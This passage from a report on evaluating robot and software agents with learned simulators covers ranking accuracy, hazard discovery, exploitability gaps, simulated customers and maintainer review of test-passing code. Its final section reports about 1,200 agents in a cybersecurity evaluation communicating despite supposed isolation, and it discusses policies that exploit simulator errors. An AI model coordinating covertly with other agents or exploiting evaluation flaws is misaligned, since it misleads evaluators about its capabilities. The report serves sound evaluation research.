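The laptop results also show where the simulation goes wrong. Guo and colleagues recorded separately whether the robot followed the instruction, which in this task meant moving its gripper to the lid. The three policies did so in 15%, 60% and 80% of real attempts and in 20%, 50% and 70% of simulated ones. The simulator was therefore fairly accurate until the robot touched the laptop. Guo and colleagues attribute the errors to the simulator's poor modelling of collisions, sliding and rotation. Real robots also tended to keep trying after a failed attempt, which the simulator sometimes did not reproduce.

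Contact is hard to simulate partly because a camera does not show everything that determines what happens next. The simulation lemma assumes that the model and the environment share a known set of states. A video generator has only images, which do not directly show how heavy or slippery an object is and may hide whether the gripper is touching it. Guo and colleagues found that simulators with a single camera view sometimes made an object jump into the gripper without contact. Adding a view from the robot's wrist greatly reduced these errors.

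Choromanski and colleagues had similar trouble with small objects. In one of their videos, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Their simulated attempts lasted only 8 seconds, and they consider generating consistent videos of a minute or more an unsolved problem.

### How good is the evidence that crude models rank well?

An evaluator who only needs to rank policies can use a simulator that gets success rates wrong, as long as its errors are similar for every policy. These three studies support using crude simulators this way, and studies with more simulated trials report even closer agreement between simulated and real results.

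*Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models* compared eight policies' results in 4,188 simulated attempts with their results on RoboArena, a ranking based on real trials. The correlation was 0.989 between the simulated and real results and 0.970 between the two rankings, about what one would get by swapping two neighbouring policies. In *Accelerating robot policy evaluation*, the video company Runway reports a correlation of 0.95 for its own simulator, also with eight policies. Human graders in that study rated the robots' progress in 1,450 simulated attempts.

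Such high correlations depend partly on how different the policies are. Suppose a simulator's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the expected correlation is about

25/√(25² + 5²) = 0.98.

If the true rates have a standard deviation of only 3 points, the same simulator has a correlation of about 0.51. A developer choosing between this week's version of a policy and last week's is usually comparing rates with a narrow spread like this.

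In the WorldGym results, according to PaperNotes, the three policies succeeded in 18.5%, 20.0% and 70.6% of real attempts, and the simulator predicted 15.5%, 23.8% and 67.4%. The simulator's ranking matches the real one, but each real figure comes from 170 attempts, so the 1.5-point difference between the two weaker policies could easily be chance. The test therefore shows that the simulator can identify a policy that succeeds more than three times as often as the others, but it provides little evidence that the simulator can distinguish policies with similar success rates.

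Choromanski and colleagues ran into this limit when they had robots handle unfamiliar objects. All the policies did badly, so it was harder to tell which were better.

They also used a measure that gives more weight to serious ranking errors. For each policy, they took the largest real difference in success between it and any policy the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averaged these differences over all policies. Swapping two policies with nearly equal real success therefore adds almost nothing to the measure.

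The study applied the same measure to a single policy under changed conditions. The simulator correctly predicted that soft toys left on the table would hurt performance least, a different background more, and an unfamiliar object most. The average error was 0.06, or 6 percentage points of real success. The videos also helped explain the failures with unfamiliar objects. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, which it had seen before.

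### Using a simulator to look for hazards

A simulator can help find dangerous behaviour even if the success rates it predicts are wrong. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add hazards to photographs of a robot's workspace, then simulated what the robot would do. In simulation, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

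A crude model is useful for flagging hazards because a real trial can expose a false alarm. A missed hazard is more serious, since nobody runs a real trial to look for it. The examples show that some of the simulator's warnings were correct, but not what share of all hazards it would find. An evaluator could use the confirmed warnings to reject a policy but not to declare one safe. A conservative model, by contrast, can prove a policy safe but may raise false alarms.

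### Unfamiliar policies

The theory of value equivalence guarantees correct values only for a stated set of policies. An experiment in an early version of *WorldGym* (2025) shows what can happen outside that set. The researchers first evaluated a policy that had produced some of the learned simulator's training data, then added increasing amounts of random noise to its movements. They measured the true success rates in a conventional physics simulator instead of on a real robot. The figures for the policy without noise are averages over four groups of tasks.

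| Policy | True success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 42% |
| A little noise | 9% | 50% |
| More noise | 6% | 28% |
| Most noise | 0% | 12% |

The simulator's predicted success rates were too low for the original policy and far too high for the noisy ones. It correctly ranked the three noisy policies, as well as the four groups of tasks by how well the original policy did on them. But it scored the original policy below the version with a little noise, although the original really succeeds 67% of the time and the other 9%. The predictions have standard errors of up to 16 points, so the reversal could be chance, but the simulator still failed to clearly separate two policies that should be easy to tell apart.

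The researchers suggest that the video generator tends to invent successes when it receives unfamiliar movements. GPT-4o, which judged the videos, is probably not the source of these false successes, because it rarely mistook a failure for a success on recordings with known results. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* also describes simulators "self-correcting" failures, and reports that adding more failures to the training data does not fully solve the problem. Guo and colleagues trained their simulator on about 19,000 failed attempts as well as 76,000 successful ones, but still found many kinds of failure that the data did not cover.

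Yu and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between predicting what usually happens next in the recordings and predicting what would happen if the robot made a particular movement. Suppose that in nearly all the recordings, the gripper closes around a cup and the cup rises. A generator could predict those videos well by learning that cups rise when grippers close, but it would then show the cup rising even if the gripper closed beside it.

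A simulator can learn the second kind of prediction from recordings only if they cover the movements in question and include whatever influenced both the choice of movement and its result. Yu and colleagues note that these conditions often hold for robots on a laboratory bench, where researchers record every command. They generally don't hold when developers train a simulator on videos of people, because a program has to guess what the movements were.

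### Policies trained inside the simulator

A policy can also become unfamiliar because a developer has trained it to do well in the simulator. This training favours any behaviour that scores higher in the simulator than it would in reality. Yu and colleagues call the difference between such a policy's predicted and real value the exploitability gap.

Choosing the policy with the highest predicted success rate tends to overestimate real performance, even when all the policies are already trained. Suppose 100 policies each succeed half the time in deployment, and the simulator's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest predicted success rate will average about 62.5%, which is 12.5 points too high. Training in the simulator can produce a larger gap because it involves far more variations, and each change can build on earlier simulator errors.

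Yu and colleagues' June 2026 survey reviewed about forty works on simulators that developers use to train, test or plan for robots. About a dozen checked whether the simulator ranked fixed policies correctly, and essentially none reported an exploitability gap. The survey relied on the measurements each work reports and did not fully audit every appendix, but a few missed cases would not change this pattern. The good rankings in the earlier studies therefore apply to policies that nobody had optimised against the simulator.

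Training in a simulator can still produce better robots. Guo and colleagues generated 400 simulated attempts per task, kept the 25 to 50 that people judged successful, and trained their best policy on them. Its success rate on unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7% to 83.4%. Human selection probably helped, because a person could discard videos in which an object moved by itself. Guo and colleagues do not expect the method to improve a robot's performance on familiar tasks, because they think the simulator is too inaccurate for that.

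An improvement of this kind does not measure the gap between predicted and real performance. If training raises a robot's real success rate to 83% but the simulator predicts 95%, the prediction is still 12 points too high. *World-Gymnast* (2026) reports training policies inside WorldGym and evaluating them both there and on real robot arms. Running the same tasks in both settings and comparing the success rates would measure the gap.

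Developers also cannot judge a simulator by how realistic its videos look. Yu and colleagues cite two benchmarks that tested this. In one, the simulators with the best-looking videos were not the most useful for evaluating policies and planning. In the other, video quality did not reliably predict whether a robot could carry out the actions shown. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) tested seven simulators on eight tasks, with more than 324,000 simulated attempts, and found that staying consistent over long videos and responding correctly to the robot's movements mattered more than short-term visual realism.

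### Simulated customers

Language agents work with software and people, so their evaluators have to simulate both. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, distinguishes the laws of physics, the rules of software, and the beliefs, goals and norms that govern social situations. A simulator can often run the real software, but there is no equivalent program it can run for people.

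Many simplified environments use a language model to play the user. In the benchmark τ-bench, for example, a model plays a customer who wants to return or exchange something, and the agent has to help without breaking the shop's rules. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Agents did worse with simulated customers than with real people on hard tasks, and better on moderately difficult ones.

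*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 real people on the same benchmark. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in too uniform a style, and showed too little frustration or ambiguity, which made the agents' work easier.

*Lost in Simulation* found that agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, so the way simulated customers write matters. An evaluator who simulates every customer as the same polite, articulate person cannot detect that difference. The average success rate might still be enough to rank two agents, but it could hide a group of customers whom the better agent serves badly.

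The customer is also part of the environment's dynamics, which the basic theory assumes are fixed. If an evaluator tests two agents with different simulated customers, a difference of up to 9 points between their scores may come from the customers. Using the same simulated customer for both removes this source of difference, though both results may still differ from what real customers would experience.

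### Code that passes its tests

A test environment for software can be very realistic and still produce the wrong verdict. The agent works on a real project's code, and a program runs automated tests on the result. But the environment usually leaves out the maintainer, who decides whether to accept a change into the project.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was good enough to accept without changes. Common problems included inadequate tests, missing documentation, formatting errors and code that would be hard to maintain.

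METR followed this with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, after adjusting for their rejection of some human-written changes that the projects had accepted.

Both studies used models that are now out of date, so the percentages may not apply to current agents. The agents also had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human programmer normally would. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only small corrections.

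The simulated environment correctly showed what the code did, but the tests measured something different from what the maintainers wanted, so a more accurate model of the software would not have helped. The theorems assume that everyone has already agreed on the reward.

Tests can still rank agents correctly if a similar share of each agent's passing work is acceptable. But suppose agent A passes the tests on 60% of tasks and agent B on 50%, and maintainers would accept half of A's passing work and 70% of B's. A scores higher on the tests, but only 30% of its attempts are acceptable, compared with 35% of B's. An evaluator can discover this only by asking maintainers to review some of the work.

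### Agents that were not alone

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with many agents that were supposed to work in isolation. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had been communicating. The evaluation was based on a false assumption about the agents' environment, which included messages from other agents.

Communication between agents matters even to an evaluator who sees everything one agent did. An agent that acts on another's discovery may appear to have found the answer itself, so its success overstates what it can do alone. Its environment also changes as the others learn more. The same action in what looks like the same situation can then have different results at different times, which violates the assumption that the environment's dynamics are fixed. An evaluator could restore that assumption by treating the whole group as one agent or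 by including the messages in the state, but must first know that the messages exist.

Communication also weakens the statistics. Evaluators usually treat separate runs as independent, so that more runs give a more precise average. If every pair of runs has a correlation of c, then n runs are worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With 1,200 runs and a correlation of just 0.01, that is about 92. The average would look more than three times as precise as it really was.

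To correct this error, the evaluator needed only to check whether information could pass between the agents. A more detailed model of the individual tasks would not have helped. The evaluator could have looked for shared storage or network connections before the test, or given one agent a distinctive piece of information and watched for it elsewhere.
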